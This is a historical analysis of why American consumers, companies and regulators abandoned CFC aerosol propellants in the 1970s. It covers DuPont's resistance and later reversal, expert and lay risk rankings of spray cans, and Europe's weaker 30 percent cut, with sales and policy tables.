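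The price of CFCs does not explain the timing either. Maxwell and Briscoe found that the overcapacity was so severe that inflation-adjusted CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade, so the manufacturers who filled the cans were not escaping a sudden rise in cost. The alternatives had been cheaper all along. SC Johnson's own history of its June 1975 decision to drop CFCs, *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, says that propane and isobutane were among the cheapest propellants available and saved the company millions of dollars.

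Some companies were already looking for replacements before anyone had heard of the ozone problem. *Aerosol Propellants Technical Service Summary*, an internal document from the chemical company Union Carbide, records that in the first half of 1973 Gillette's international division wanted blends that could replace pure CFC propellant. So a few manufacturers might have used less CFC in the later 1970s anyway, though probably not 40 percent less. Manufacturers had kept using CFCs despite the price because of their advantages, including a fine, steady spray that left no smell or stain.

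Lower cost also mattered to shoppers. But products without CFCs had been a few cents cheaper before 1974 too, and millions of people had bought the CFC sprays anyway. The price difference made it easier for them to switch once they had another reason.

### Other worries about spray cans

People also objected to aerosols for reasons other than ozone. The Press' *Aerosol Sprays* (1975), a New Zealand newspaper report on an American petition, mentions a fear that people were inhaling the spray in closed rooms. The CPSC also rejected a request to require explosion-proof cans, for lack of evidence that explosions posed an unreasonable risk. The IMOS task force knew about such objections and deliberately left them out of its report on ozone.

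Some of the danger from inhaling aerosols was real. Hoffmann and Klauder wrote that CFC propellants had caused numerous deaths among people who inhaled them to become intoxicated, probably by disturbing the heart's rhythm. In one experiment, dogs breathed CFC-11 and were then injected with adrenalin. One of 12 dogs developed a severe irregular heartbeat when the gas made up 0.5 percent of the air, and five of 12 did at 1 percent. Ordinary users breathed far less. The atmospheric scientist Ralph Cicerone said in 1974 that the air of a beauty parlour contained about one part of CFC per million, one five-thousandth of the lower concentration in the experiment. He thought the other ingredients in the cans were worse for the women who worked there.

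These worries probably made some people more willing to give up sprays. They also applied to cans without CFCs, so they could help explain why shoppers avoided aerosols in general. But there is no sign that they suddenly grew much stronger in late 1974, as the ozone story did.

### What people read and watched

The news reached the public in the second week of September 1974. Two days after the wire services carried Cicerone's calculations, Stoll (1974) interviewed him for *Planet News*, a column in the Ann Arbor Sun. Cicerone was tired from answering calls from friends, reporters and strangers, and said that "ordinary lay people" had been "really scared". Small children in his neighbourhood had come to him about it. One man had searched his house for spray cans, found more than he expected and decided that 80 percent of them were unnecessary. People who seek out a scientist are likely to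 be more worried than most, and Stoll noted that there was no panic in the streets. But the man's search shows how quickly someone could act on the news.

The article also made the danger seem close. It said that by 1985 or 1990 CFCs threatened to destroy ozone faster than nature could replace it, and that the loss could be as much as 10 percent. Rowland and Molina expected losses of that size to take much longer. A reader in 1974 could easily have concluded that the damage was only ten or fifteen years away. Readers might have taken it less seriously if the newspapers had said it would come in the middle of the next century.

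Television took up the subject during the 1974–75 season. In an episode of *All in the Family*, a comedy watched by some 40 million people, a young husband explains to his wife why he does not want children, picks up her hair spray and calls it a killer. Gill adds that Time and even Sports Illustrated gave the ozone story prominent coverage. In 1975 a business weekly ran an article on why aerosols were under attack, and a magazine for schoolteachers covered the dispute. Science News wrote about the federal task force's June report in *End of Aerosol Age?* (1975), whose headline continued "Federal Report Says Probably."

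The coverage continued as the government moved towards a ban. In 1976, Time's *Ozone Alert* told readers that the predicted ozone loss would add about 200 cases of malignant melanoma a year to the existing 8,400 among Americans. The next year, when the agencies published their timetable, Time asked whether the spray can was about to disappear. Anyone who followed the news would have heard about the danger several times before the deadline.

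### Why a spray can was easy to give up

The story connected a frightening disease to a product that most households owned, which gave people more reason to change what they bought than publicity alone would have. Ozone had been in the news since the dispute over supersonic aircraft, but according to Resources for the Future's *Negotiating agreements on global change*, it became an important political issue in the United States only when scientists connected it to spray cans. Few people could do anything about a supersonic airliner that did not yet exist, but almost anyone could stop buying spray deodorant.

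In 1975, shoppers could not easily tell what gas was in a spray can, because few labels mentioned the propellant. Gill's claim that CFCs were "easily identifiable in consumer products" was hardly true then. The FDA proposed its national warning only after it had decided on a phase-out. The label was to say that the product contained a chlorofluorocarbon that "may harm the public health and environment by reducing ozone". Before that, the safest choice for a worried shopper was to avoid all sprays, and some probably did.

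It also helped that sticks and pumps were cheap, familiar alternatives to sprays. CFC-12 from a refrigerator does as much damage to ozone as CFC-12 from a can of hair spray, but people did not give up refrigerators. In the countries covered by the UNFCCC table, sales of CFC-12 for propellants fell by 31 percent between 1976 and 1978, while sales for refrigeration and air conditioning rose by 25 percent. But alternatives alone were not enough, since Europeans could buy sticks and pumps too, but they heard less about ozone and mostly kept buying sprays.

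One explanation is that Americans weighed the costs and benefits. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses this reasoning to explain why the United States later supported the Montreal Protocol. He argues that the country expected to gain so much from protecting the ozone layer, at so little cost, that the measures would have been worthwhile even if no other country had joined. He notes that people also judge risks by how easily they can think of examples (the availability heuristic), but he concentrates on material interests.

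This reasoning works less well for a single shopper. The United States produced nearly half of the world's CFCs, so it could noticeably reduce the damage by acting alone. One person who gave up hair spray kept a few ounces of gas per can out of the atmosphere, too little to detectably change anyone's risk of skin cancer, including their own. A purely self-interested shopper would have kept using the spray and left the sacrifice to others, unless the alternative was cheaper or just as good.

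For many products, switching from aerosols was easy or nearly so, and even a weak motive could be enough. Some people probably wanted to avoid contributing to the harm. Others may have wrongly thought that using the can put them in immediate danger of skin cancer, or may have been tired of paying extra for a spray. Without a survey from those years, nobody can say how common each motive was. The behaviour shows that many Americans found the warning credible enough to accept a small inconvenience, but not how alarmed they were or whether they would have accepted a large one.

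## How did the industry resist, and why did its resistance weaken?

CFC manufacturers argued for more than a decade that governments should wait for better evidence before restricting the chemicals. Companies that bought CFCs for spray cans had much less reason to defend them, and some stopped using them as early as June 1975. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, opposed new restrictions until 1986, when it began to support limits on world emissions. In 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

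### What each company stood to lose

DuPont had the most to lose. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, it owned more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Five other American companies and thirteen foreign ones also made the gases. Whenever a customer switched to a hydrocarbon propellant or a hand pump, these manufacturers lost a sale.

A brand owner such as Gillette could sell the same deodorant with another propellant or as a stick. Makers of cans and valves could also supply hydrocarbon sprays, so a CFC ban probably threatened them less than shoppers giving up sprays. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners depended on CFCs much more. Their trade association testified at federal and state hearings that there was "no known refrigerant" to replace CFCs, according to *Tackling Energy Conservation, Efficiency* (ACHR News, 2002).

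Trade associations did much of the public arguing. Skepticblog's *Reflections on another environmental debate* (2012) describes a publicity campaign by the Manufacturing Chemists Association and the Chemical Specialties Manufacturers Association, which hired a British professor, Richard Scorer, to speak against the theory. Pielke, in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges* (2026), calls Scorer's 1975 American tour an inconsequential sideshow. For the ban, that seems right, since the agencies relied on the federal task force and the National Academy, which both took the theory seriously.

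The manufacturers also paid for research. In 1972, two years before the warning, DuPont invited other producers to study whether CFCs in the air could harm plants or animals. Nineteen companies joined the programme, which eventually spent at least $20 million, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). In its early years, the programme was small compared with the government's effort. Lubkin reported that the companies would have committed $1 million to $1.2 million by the end of 1975, while federal agencies were spending $14.2 million in a single year.

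The companies may well have hoped, as Skepticblog suggests, that the money would produce results against Molina and Rowland. But some of it went to an instrument for measuring chlorine and ClO in the stratosphere. The federal task force wanted this measurement most, and its results could just as easily have confirmed the theory.

### The argument for waiting

Richard Ward, a DuPont researcher, gave perhaps the best version of the industry's case to a cosmetics audience in *The Future of Fluorocarbons, Status Report* (1976). He accepted that CFCs reached the stratosphere and released chlorine there, but doubted that the models included all the important chemistry. Measurements of hydrogen chloride differed sharply from the predictions, and chemists had only just realised that chlorine nitrate mattered. Nobody had detected an effect on ozone from trace gases, volcanoes or nuclear tests, which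 at least put an upper limit on the damage.

Ward was right about chlorine nitrate. But scientists' incomplete understanding of the chemistry could also have led them to underestimate the danger, and the predicted ozone loss rose again in 1977.

The industry also wanted the government to carry the burden of proof. Schulz reported that in 1975 it accused the federal task force of "pre-judging" the issue and said regulators should presume CFCs innocent until conclusively proven guilty. By 1976, according to Ward, the industry was supporting a federal bill with a much lower standard, which would have required only a finding of "probable harm" before any restriction. The Academy's report that September arguably met that standard.

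The companies made similar arguments to state legislators, who were considering bills in a dozen states. The Nevada Assembly's *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes* (1975) record a hearing on 30 April 1975 on a bill to ban aerosol containers from January 1980. Clark Coffman of DuPont's Freon division asked the committee to wait two or three years for research that would be complete by the end of 1977. He said the state might have to reverse itself if it acted on a theory. He added that Nevada released only one-sixteenth of 1 percent of the world's CFCs, so federal action would matter more.

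He had a point about Nevada's share, and a company selling nationwide had good reason to want one set of rules. But the bill already allowed time for the research, because the ban would have started two years after Coffman's own deadline. Legislators could have passed it, then repealed it if the studies cleared CFCs, although companies would have had to start preparing before then.

Local businesses worried more about jobs. DuPont cited 200,000 workers nationally, but Capitol Packaging, which filled cans of hair spray and rug cleaner in Sparks, employed about 35. Its plant manager said the bill would put the company out of business. That was plausible, because the bill covered aerosol containers in general, so the plant could not have survived by switching gases. A representative of air-conditioning contractors, who used the same kind of gas, opposed the bill and said the line had to be drawn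 somewhere. One man, speaking as an ordinary citizen, said he did not want to go back to a shaving brush. By mid-1976 only Oregon and New York had passed laws, and New York's merely required labels.

Coffman also told the committee that DuPont would withdraw the products voluntarily if studies showed that they damaged ozone. Two months later DuPont made the same promise in an advertisement that filled most of a New York Times page. Lubkin reported that DuPont was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard. The promise left DuPont to decide which evidence was reputable. The Academy broadly confirmed the theory in September 1976, but DuPont continued to make CFCs.

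### What a delay would have cost

According to Ward, waiting until 1978 to act would lower ozone by at most an "undetectable" 0.5 percent, with the loss peaking in the mid-1980s and then shrinking. He attributed just over 0.1 percent to American sprays and compared that to moving about eight miles closer to the equator.

These figures fit the Academy's. Its limit of one-sixth of 1 percent was for a two-year delay in halving releases, so a two-year delay in stopping them completely would reduce ozone by at most about one-third of 1 percent. Ward's number was higher, probably because it did not account for chlorine nitrate. Dividing it by 1.85, the Academy's correction for that compound, gives 0.27 percent.

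An ozone loss too small to detect can still do some harm. The federal task force's median estimate was that a lasting loss of 0.1 percent would cause about 600 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, few of them fatal. But the industry was right that a single short delay would do little harm.

DuPont underestimated how long the research would take. In 1975 it said that developing "definitive information" would take three years. In a September 1986 position statement, it wrote that adequate understanding was still many years away and that it had opposed further regulation while it waited for the science. The Academy's figures imply that each year of full emissions would lead to an extra loss of roughly 0.1 to 0.17 percent of the ozone. If governments had accepted DuPont's argument from the start and done nothing for those eleven years, the extra loss would have been between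 1 and 2 percent. This estimate assumes constant emissions, but before 1974 they had been growing by about 10 percent a year.

### The brand owners leave

On 17 June 1975, seven weeks after the Nevada hearing, SC Johnson announced that it had removed CFCs from all its production lines. NJIT lists the company as the fifth-largest American manufacturer of aerosols. Its chief executive, Sam Johnson, said only that the company's scientists thought the theory "may be possible", a far lower standard of evidence than DuPont had set for itself.

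SC Johnson describes its decision to drop CFCs as an act of conscience, and the company also clearly benefited from it. It saved money on propellant and had less to change than a hair spray maker, since most household sprays already used other gases. It also planned to label its cans as free of "fluorocarbons claimed to harm the ozone layer". The label gave worried shoppers a reason to keep buying SC Johnson's sprays and to question its competitors' products.

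But the decision was also costly. The company stopped selling aerosols in several countries where it had no alternative ready, and it gave up its antiperspirant business in Britain, where it led the market. A company interested only in cheaper gas could have switched one product at a time. Other executives were furious, and Johnson used to tell of one who stood up at a meeting and shouted at him that he would "ruin" the industry.

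Gillette and others followed. Andersen and colleagues, who took part in the later effort to replace CFCs, say that almost every American company had stopped using them in aerosols before the 1978 ban. That must be an exaggeration, since in 1977 the agencies still expected the ban to affect about a billion cans a year. Even so, the loss of customers was serious for CFC manufacturers. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that it put as much as 25 percent of DuPont's CFC business at risk.

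DuPont had hoped to sell these customers a different fluorocarbon. Its chemists were testing two, FC-22 and FC-142b. Both contain hydrogen, so hydroxyl breaks down most of the gas before it reaches the ozone layer. By mid-1976, according to Ward, DuPont had used them to make working versions of all the major spray products, but FC-142b was flammable and the company was still looking for something better. A delay of two or three years would have given DuPont time to develop its own replacement, as well as time for research. The customers and the agencies moved too fast for that, and a spokesman complained that the schedule "leaves us without a short-term replacement for aerosol products".

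Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who became DuPont's chairman in 1974, thought companies did better by helping to write laws than by fighting them. In 1976 he had a senior executive work with Congress and the EPA on the Toxic Substances Control Act, which the EPA later used to restrict CFC propellants.

### The Alliance and the shelved substitutes

After the ban, the dispute moved to refrigeration, air conditioning and foams. In 1980 the EPA proposed to limit total CFC production. DuPont helped to organise a new lobby of producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, chaired by E. Douglas Kenna of the air-conditioning company Carrier. More than 200 people came to its first meeting in August. The Alliance called the ozone theory unproven and warned of damage to the economy. In 1981 members of both houses of Congress introduced bills to postpone the rules until the theory had been verified.

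The Alliance soon had little to fight. The press had lost interest, and the Reagan administration did not want new rules. The Academy was also lowering its forecast of ozone loss, which was about 16 percent in 1979. Pielke gives the later estimates as 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and 2 to 4 percent in 1983.

DuPont then stopped funding its research on substitutes. It had spent about $70 million on this work in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005). Its chemists had found several compounds that would work in some existing uses, and the company published the findings in 1980. But estimates from the later 1980s put the cost of substitutes at three to ten times that of CFCs, and no customer would pay that much while CFCs were legal.

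The refrigeration industry's claim that it had no known substitute was true only in a narrow sense. DuPont wrote in 1986 that CFC-22 was already produced on a large scale and could replace CFC-12 in more refrigerators and air conditioners if manufacturers designed equipment for it. It thought companies could introduce substitutes in volume within about five years, given the right incentives. Falkner argues that such knowledge gave chemical companies "technological power". Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so officials depended on the chemical industry to tell them how soon the world could do without CFCs.

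### DuPont's change of position

By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had brought world CFC production back to its level before the American ban. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. The next summer two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the models and concluded that continued growth in production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every case they tested. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

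DuPont did not mention the Antarctic discovery in its statement that September. It said that current emissions posed no immediate danger, but that scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth and might not be able to for decades. It would therefore be "prudent to limit worldwide emissions". In 1975 DuPont had treated uncertainty as a reason to wait because it expected an answer soon, but it now supported limits because it no longer expected one soon.

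Falkner writes that DuPont "single-handedly" broke the industry's united front against international restrictions. This fairly describes the chemical manufacturers, since European producers were still suspicious. In the United States, the change was more of a joint effort, because DuPont spent months winning over the CFC users in the Alliance and waited for the Alliance to announce its support for limits before publicly supporting them itself.

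DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which required countries to halve CFC production by about the end of the century, but it still saw no case for an immediate cut. In March 1988, an international panel that included McFarland reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. Within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

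### Science or profit?

DuPont's managers said they had simply followed the science. One told Congress that in the week of the 1988 decision nobody had discussed how it would affect the company's finances. The timing partly supports their account, since the announcement came soon after the panel's report. But by then DuPont had revived its research on substitutes, and Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company made the real decision in 1986, when the evidence was weaker.

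They think the main motive in 1986 was commercial. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with poor margins. The substitutes were hard to make, so fewer companies could compete and prices would be higher. DuPont also preferred a treaty to another American law. They say American producers had lost about 20 percent of the world market because of the aerosol ban, while Europeans went on selling CFCs for sprays, and that DuPont backed the treaty only after US officials assured it that European companies would gain no advantage.

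The possibility of profit cannot be the whole explanation, because DuPont had known about the substitutes since the 1970s and had shelved them. The substitutes could make money only if governments restricted CFCs, which began to look likely in 1986. The EPA was saying that an 85 percent cut was needed to stop chlorine from accumulating, and both Steed and the Alliance's director believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. Scientific findings and public concern about the Antarctic ozone hole had created the threat of regulation, and the substitutes gave DuPont a way to cope with restrictions.

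DuPont's later behaviour also suggests that profit mattered. It planned to meet up to 40 percent of future demand with HCFCs, hydrogen-containing relatives of CFCs that do less damage to ozone. When environmental groups proposed banning many of these too, a DuPont spokesman warned Congress in 1990 to be sceptical of claims that other technologies were ready. This position suited DuPont's investments, though a company guided only by the ozone evidence might have taken it too, since HCFCs were much better than CFCs.

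Pielke suggests a different commercial motive, that DuPont wanted new products because its original CFC patents were about to expire. This is unlikely because CFCs had been on the market since the early 1930s and American patents then lasted 17 years, so the original ones would have expired long before. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part.

Reputation probably affected the timing of the 1988 announcement more than its substance. DuPont's head of external affairs argued that if the company hesitated, a rival would announce first and get the credit. There is little sign that fear of lawsuits mattered. Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, do not list it among the company's reasons, and a skin cancer patient would have found it almost impossible to prove that a particular manufacturer's gas had caused the disease.

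Profit is a weaker explanation for the refrigeration engineers' resistance. *Dynamics of Doubt* (Saha, 2025) examines their professional society, ASHRAE, whose members were well placed to develop safer equipment. Many of them instead treated the concern about CFCs as an attack on engineering and on American technological leadership. They kept expressing doubt even after DuPont, which had more money at stake than any engineer, had accepted controls. *Consumers of Doubt* (Saha, 2017), an earlier thesis, attributes this to a strong faith in technology, which talk of scientific uncertainty made easier to maintain. Self-interest may also have played some part, since the engineers' employers depended on CFCs.

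## Were scientists more alarmed about spray cans than the public was?

A few atmospheric chemists worried about spray cans before the public heard of the problem. After the news broke in September 1974, many shoppers acted sooner than the National Academy of Sciences thought the government needed to. Scientists disagreed about how urgent the danger was. In the best-known comparison of expert and lay opinion from the 1970s, the experts rated spray cans as less risky than any of three lay groups did. However, those experts were not atmospheric chemists, and they were asked about deaths in general. Long after the ban removed CFCs from nearly all American sprays, most Americans still thought sprays were bad for the environment.

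### The risk rankings

*Rating the Risks* (1979), by the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, compared how four groups of people judged the risks of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, swimming, food colouring and spray cans. Three of the groups were from Eugene, Oregon: college students, members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), and members of the Active Club (a service club for business and professional people). The fourth group consisted of professional risk assessors from around the country.

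Everyone first put the 30 items in order from least to most risky. They then gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant that something was 20 times as risky. The groups ranked spray cans as follows:

| Group | Number of people | Rank of spray cans (1 = riskiest of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| College students | 30 | 13 |
| League of Women Voters | 40 | 14 |
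| Active Club | 25 | 23 |
| Risk experts | 15 | 26 |

The experts ranked spray cans lower than all three lay groups did, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the hazard had mainly worried experts. But the Active Club ranked them only three places higher than the experts did and ten places lower than the students did, so it was closer to the experts than to the students.

A gap of three places probably means very little in groups this small, because many of the less risky items get nearly the same score. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online, 33 of whom scored the risks. In their results, 11 of the 30 items scored between 17 and 25, so a few points could move an item several places. The gap of 12 or 13 places between the experts and the League members or students is harder to dismiss.

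Even that gap may not be due to expertise. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public, or more accurately. They criticised the methods of the early studies and found that social and demographic differences between the groups confounded the results of later ones. Such differences could also explain the rankings of spray cans. The League members lived in the first state to ban CFC sprays, and the original researchers described them as "a generally liberal, environmentally minded group". The Active Club's members lived in the same city but were mostly in business, and they ranked spray cans about as low as the experts did.

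### What the experts were judging

The experts included a geographer, an environmental policy analyst, an economist, a lawyer, a biologist, a biochemist and a government regulator of hazardous materials. They probably knew about the ozone theory from the news and official reports, as other well-informed people did, so their ranking is poor evidence of what atmospheric chemists thought.

These experts also seem to have understood "risk" more narrowly than the lay groups. The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' scores had a correlation of 0.92 with those estimates, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. Spray cans were apparently among the five items without an estimate, so an expert thinking about annual deaths would have had to guess, and would probably have guessed low.

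*Resources* reported an estimate that past CFC releases had already reduced ozone by about 0.5 percent, far too little to detect. A rough calculation from the median figure of the Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere suggests that a lasting loss of that size would cause about 3,000 extra cases of non-melanoma skin cancer a year in the United States, about 30 of them fatal. Most of those deaths would come decades later, while nearly 50,000 Americans a year were already dying on the roads. Someone could accept everything Molina and Rowland had said, and want a ban, and still rank spray cans near the bottom of a list of things that kill people.

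The experts gave some weight to slow harms. They ranked X-rays seventh, whereas the League members ranked them 22nd, and X-rays kill mainly through cancers that appear years later. But doctors had been using X-rays for decades, so some of those deaths were already happening. Most of the deaths from ozone loss would come later, and only if people went on releasing CFCs. The experts may also have been questioned later than the League members, whose answers the researchers had written up by October 1976. If the experts answered after the agencies announced the phase-out, they could reasonably have thought the danger was passing.

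The question also left out most of the harm that chemists expected from ozone loss. Fox-Glassman and Weber, who copied the original instructions as closely as they could, asked people to consider "the risk of dying". Few of the predicted skin cancers would be fatal, and damage to crops or the climate would count only if it killed someone. An atmospheric chemist who worried mainly about those effects might have given spray cans a low score as well.

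### Were lay people thinking of ozone?

Another part of the study suggests that the League members were thinking at least partly of ozone, though they and the students may also have had other dangers in mind, such as explosions or inhaling the contents. The researchers asked people to rate each item on nine characteristics, such as whether people took the risk voluntarily and how much they dreaded it. One scale ran from 1, for a hazard that kills people one at a time, to 7, for one that kills large numbers at once. In 2013 spray cans scored 2.56 on this scale, 1.26 points lower than in the original study, so the League members must have given them about 3.8, when the average for all 30 items was 2.5. An exploding can or a bathroom full of hair spray does not kill large numbers of people, so it is hard to see what besides ozone could explain such a high score.

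According to *Rating the Risks*, all four groups gave broadly similar ratings on the nine characteristics. If that was true of spray cans, the experts, like the lay groups, thought spray cans could harm many people at once. But the experts' risk scores were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics. The lay groups gave higher risk scores to hazards they dreaded and to those whose accidents they thought were likely to be fatal. League members and students also gave higher scores to hazards they thought could kill many people in a disastrous year. The experts and the lay groups may therefore have disagreed more about what should count as a risk than about spray cans.

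People can rank a product's risk low and still want the product to be safer. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked 76 League members which risks they would accept, and the members generally considered current levels too high. The 2013 answers show how much perceived risk and acceptability can differ. People rated handguns the riskiest of the 30 items, but on average they accepted about the current level of risk. They ranked spray cans 21st, but said spray cans would have to be 1.8 times safer. They also rated the benefit of spray cans third-lowest, which may be why they would not accept even a small risk. US agencies had reasoned in much the same way in the 1970s when they started with non-essential uses. Across the whole list, though, Fox-Glassman and Weber found no tendency for people to accept more risk from more useful things.

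### How worried the atmospheric scientists were

The most worried scientists included Rowland and Donald Hunten, who wanted an end to CFC propellants, and Michael McElroy, who expected ozone to fall much faster than Rowland did. The Academy's 1976 committee was calmer. It expected regulation to become necessary but thought nobody could yet say how soon or how strict it should be, because scientists might still discover a process in the lower atmosphere that removed CFCs, or a reaction in the stratosphere that the models had left out. On climate, the committee found that a warming of 0.5°C from CFCs would probably have little effect on crops and natural ecosystems, except where farming was already marginal. Time magazine wrote that the committee's advice to wait made sense.

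Rowland and the Academy made similar estimates of the eventual ozone loss. They disagreed mainly about what to do while the research continued. Rowland emphasised how long the damage would last, while the Academy's committee emphasised how slowly it would begin. Both points were correct, but they did not settle whether to act in 1976 or 1978.

Other scientists doubted the theory itself, and for a while in 1976 they seemed to be winning. *Aerosol danger in doubt* (1976), a short item in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, repeated a London Observer report that laboratory work had convinced many chemists that the theory was wrong. According to the report, high-altitude air samples showed that scientists had greatly overestimated the effect on ozone, and even the theory's most active supporters were questioning their earlier conclusions.

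There was some truth in this, since Rowland and Molina's own work on chlorine nitrate had cut the predicted loss by almost half. But the remaining loss could still be serious, and they had not concluded that the theory was wrong. A newspaper reader in May 1976 could easily have thought that scientists were becoming less worried, though the Academy broadly confirmed the theory four months later.

### What the public did

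By then many Americans had already cut back on sprays. Probably at least half of the pre-ban fall in CFC releases from sprays came in 1975, the year before the Academy reported. The shoppers who cut back because of ozone therefore acted on the first warnings and news coverage, without waiting for the country's leading scientific body to settle the question.

Shoppers' choices don't show that they were more alarmed than the Academy's committee. A shopper only had to decide whether to buy a roll-on instead of a spray, which cost almost nothing and was easy to reverse. The committee had to decide whether the government should force a whole industry to change. A mild worry would be enough reason to switch to a roll-on, but perhaps not to recommend regulation.

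People's behaviour as citizens suggests that their worry was mostly mild. Public alarm, a widespread belief that a hazard is serious, is different from public pressure, which is action that hurts companies or officials. Shoppers put pressure on companies by not buying sprays, but there is much less evidence of pressure on the government. The FDA received only about seventy submissions on its proposed ban. Most people never comment on a proposed federal rule, so the small number doesn't show that the public was indifferent, but it doesn't suggest mass alarm either.

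Senators do not seem to have felt much pressure either. On 5 August 1976, they voted on an amendment by Bob Packwood of Oregon to ban CFC sprays from January 1978, unless the EPA decided that the chemicals posed no significant risk. They rejected it 64 to 28, according to the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that scores legislators on their votes. The election was three months away, and if voters had been demanding a ban, more senators would probably have supported one. Some opponents may simply have wanted to see the Academy's report, which came out the following month.

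The League of Conservation Voters made that report sound more urgent than it was. In its summary of the vote, the League wrote that the Academy's panel "recommended tough restrictions" without setting a deadline, but the Academy had advised the government to wait before deciding whether to regulate. People who learned about the science from campaigners would have thought scientists were more alarmed than the Academy was, and readers of the Observer's story would have thought scientists were hardly alarmed.

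There does not seem to be a good national poll from 1974 to 1977 showing how many Americans believed the warning and how serious they thought it was. A poll from 1987–88 is too late, because by then people had heard about the Antarctic ozone hole. The Oregon rankings come from the right decade, but 95 people from one city cannot represent the whole country. They do show that some groups of lay people in Eugene took spray cans fairly seriously and others did not.

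### Sprays after the ban

In a 2002 RoperASW poll, 60 percent of Americans still thought aerosol products such as hair spray, shaving foam and bug spray were bad for the environment, according to Crown Holdings' *Aerosol Industry Marks 25th Anniversary of CFC-Free Products* (2003). By then fewer than 1 percent of American aerosols contained CFCs, mostly products such as asthma inhalers. An executive at Crown, which makes spray cans, complained that many people didn't know this and often avoided aerosols as a result.

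Crown had an obvious interest in treating the 60 percent as misinformed. Many probably did think that sprays still damaged the ozone layer, since the original warning had received far more publicity than the change of propellant. But the question, as Crown reported it, was about the environment, not ozone, so some people may have been thinking of wasted metal or of smog, to which hydrocarbon propellants contribute. The poll also does not show how strongly anyone felt, and people who considered sprays bad for the environment could still have bought them.

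The 2013 ratings suggest that fear of spray cans had faded. Of the 30 items, only bicycles, home appliances and swimming inspired less dread. Spray cans had also lost more of their reputation for killing many people at once than any other item. Fox-Glassman and Weber think that stricter regulation of aerosols may explain this. Public concern had outlasted the danger from CFC sprays, but by 2013 it was probably closer to vague disapproval than alarm.

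## Why did most of Europe not follow, given the same science?

European governments read the same studies as the American agencies, and British scientists calculated similar ozone losses. Most of these governments still decided against banning CFC sprays. British ministers trusted the models less than American officials did. They also had a large industry to protect and faced little pressure from worried shoppers.

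In late April 1977, officials from the main countries that made and used CFCs met in Washington. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1977)387* (1977), most delegations thought there was cause for concern but wanted more research and a review in the second half of 1978. Two weeks later the United States formally proposed its ban.

### Which countries banned CFC sprays?

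Accounts differ on which country was first. Gill names the United States, followed by Canada and Norway, and leaves out Sweden. EarthSky's *Sweden went 1st in banning aerosol sprays on January 23, 1978* puts Sweden first.

Official records mostly reconcile the two accounts. The United States was the first country to announce a plan and to enforce a ban, while Sweden was probably the first to commit itself to one. The American agencies announced a phase-out in October 1976 but did not issue the final rule until 17 March 1978. On 7 February 1978 a member of the House of Lords asked whether Britain would "follow the example of Sweden" (Hansard, 1978), so Sweden had announced its ban before the American rule was final. But Sweden's ban was due to start on 30 June 1979, according to the EPA, eight months after the first American deadline.

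| Country | Made CFCs? | Policy on CFC sprays |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Ban, in force from October 1978 |
| Sweden | No | Ban, due to start in June 1979 |
| Canada | Yes | Voluntary cuts by 1978, then a ban |
| Norway | No | Ban, probably from about 1980 or 1981 |
| Denmark | No | European Community cut, then a ban later in the 1980s |
| Netherlands | Yes | Warning labels and the Community cut |
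| Switzerland | No | Voluntary cuts |
| Britain, France, Italy, West Germany | Yes | Community cut |
| Japan | Yes | No ban |

The dates of the Canadian and Norwegian restrictions are hard to establish. In October 1978 Canada was still drafting rules. In a text written after December 1979, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe listed both countries among those that were limiting CFC sprays or preparing to.

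### The European Community's 30 percent cut

The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, decided slowly. In May 1978 its governments agreed to encourage research into alternatives and to stop CFC production capacity from growing. That December, West Germany hosted a conference in Munich and then asked its partners to cut CFC use in sprays to 30 percent below the 1975 level by the start of 1981. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1979)242* (1979) moved the baseline to 1976 and the deadline to the end of 1981. Ministers agreed to this on 17 December 1979 and formally adopted it in March 1980, along with a freeze on capacity.

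Critics say the target was almost meaningless because use had already fallen by 28 percent, a figure Gill repeats. Yearly sales in the European Commission's *Chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1982) show that 28 percent is the figure for 1980, the year the decision took effect.

| Year | CFC-11 and CFC-12 sold for sprays in the Community (tonnes) | Change from 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 176,914 | |
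| 1977 | 162,568 | −8.1% |
| 1978 | 150,424 | −15.0% |
| 1979 | 136,552 | −22.8% |
| 1980 | 126,442 | −28.5% |
| 1981 | 116,139 | −34.4% |

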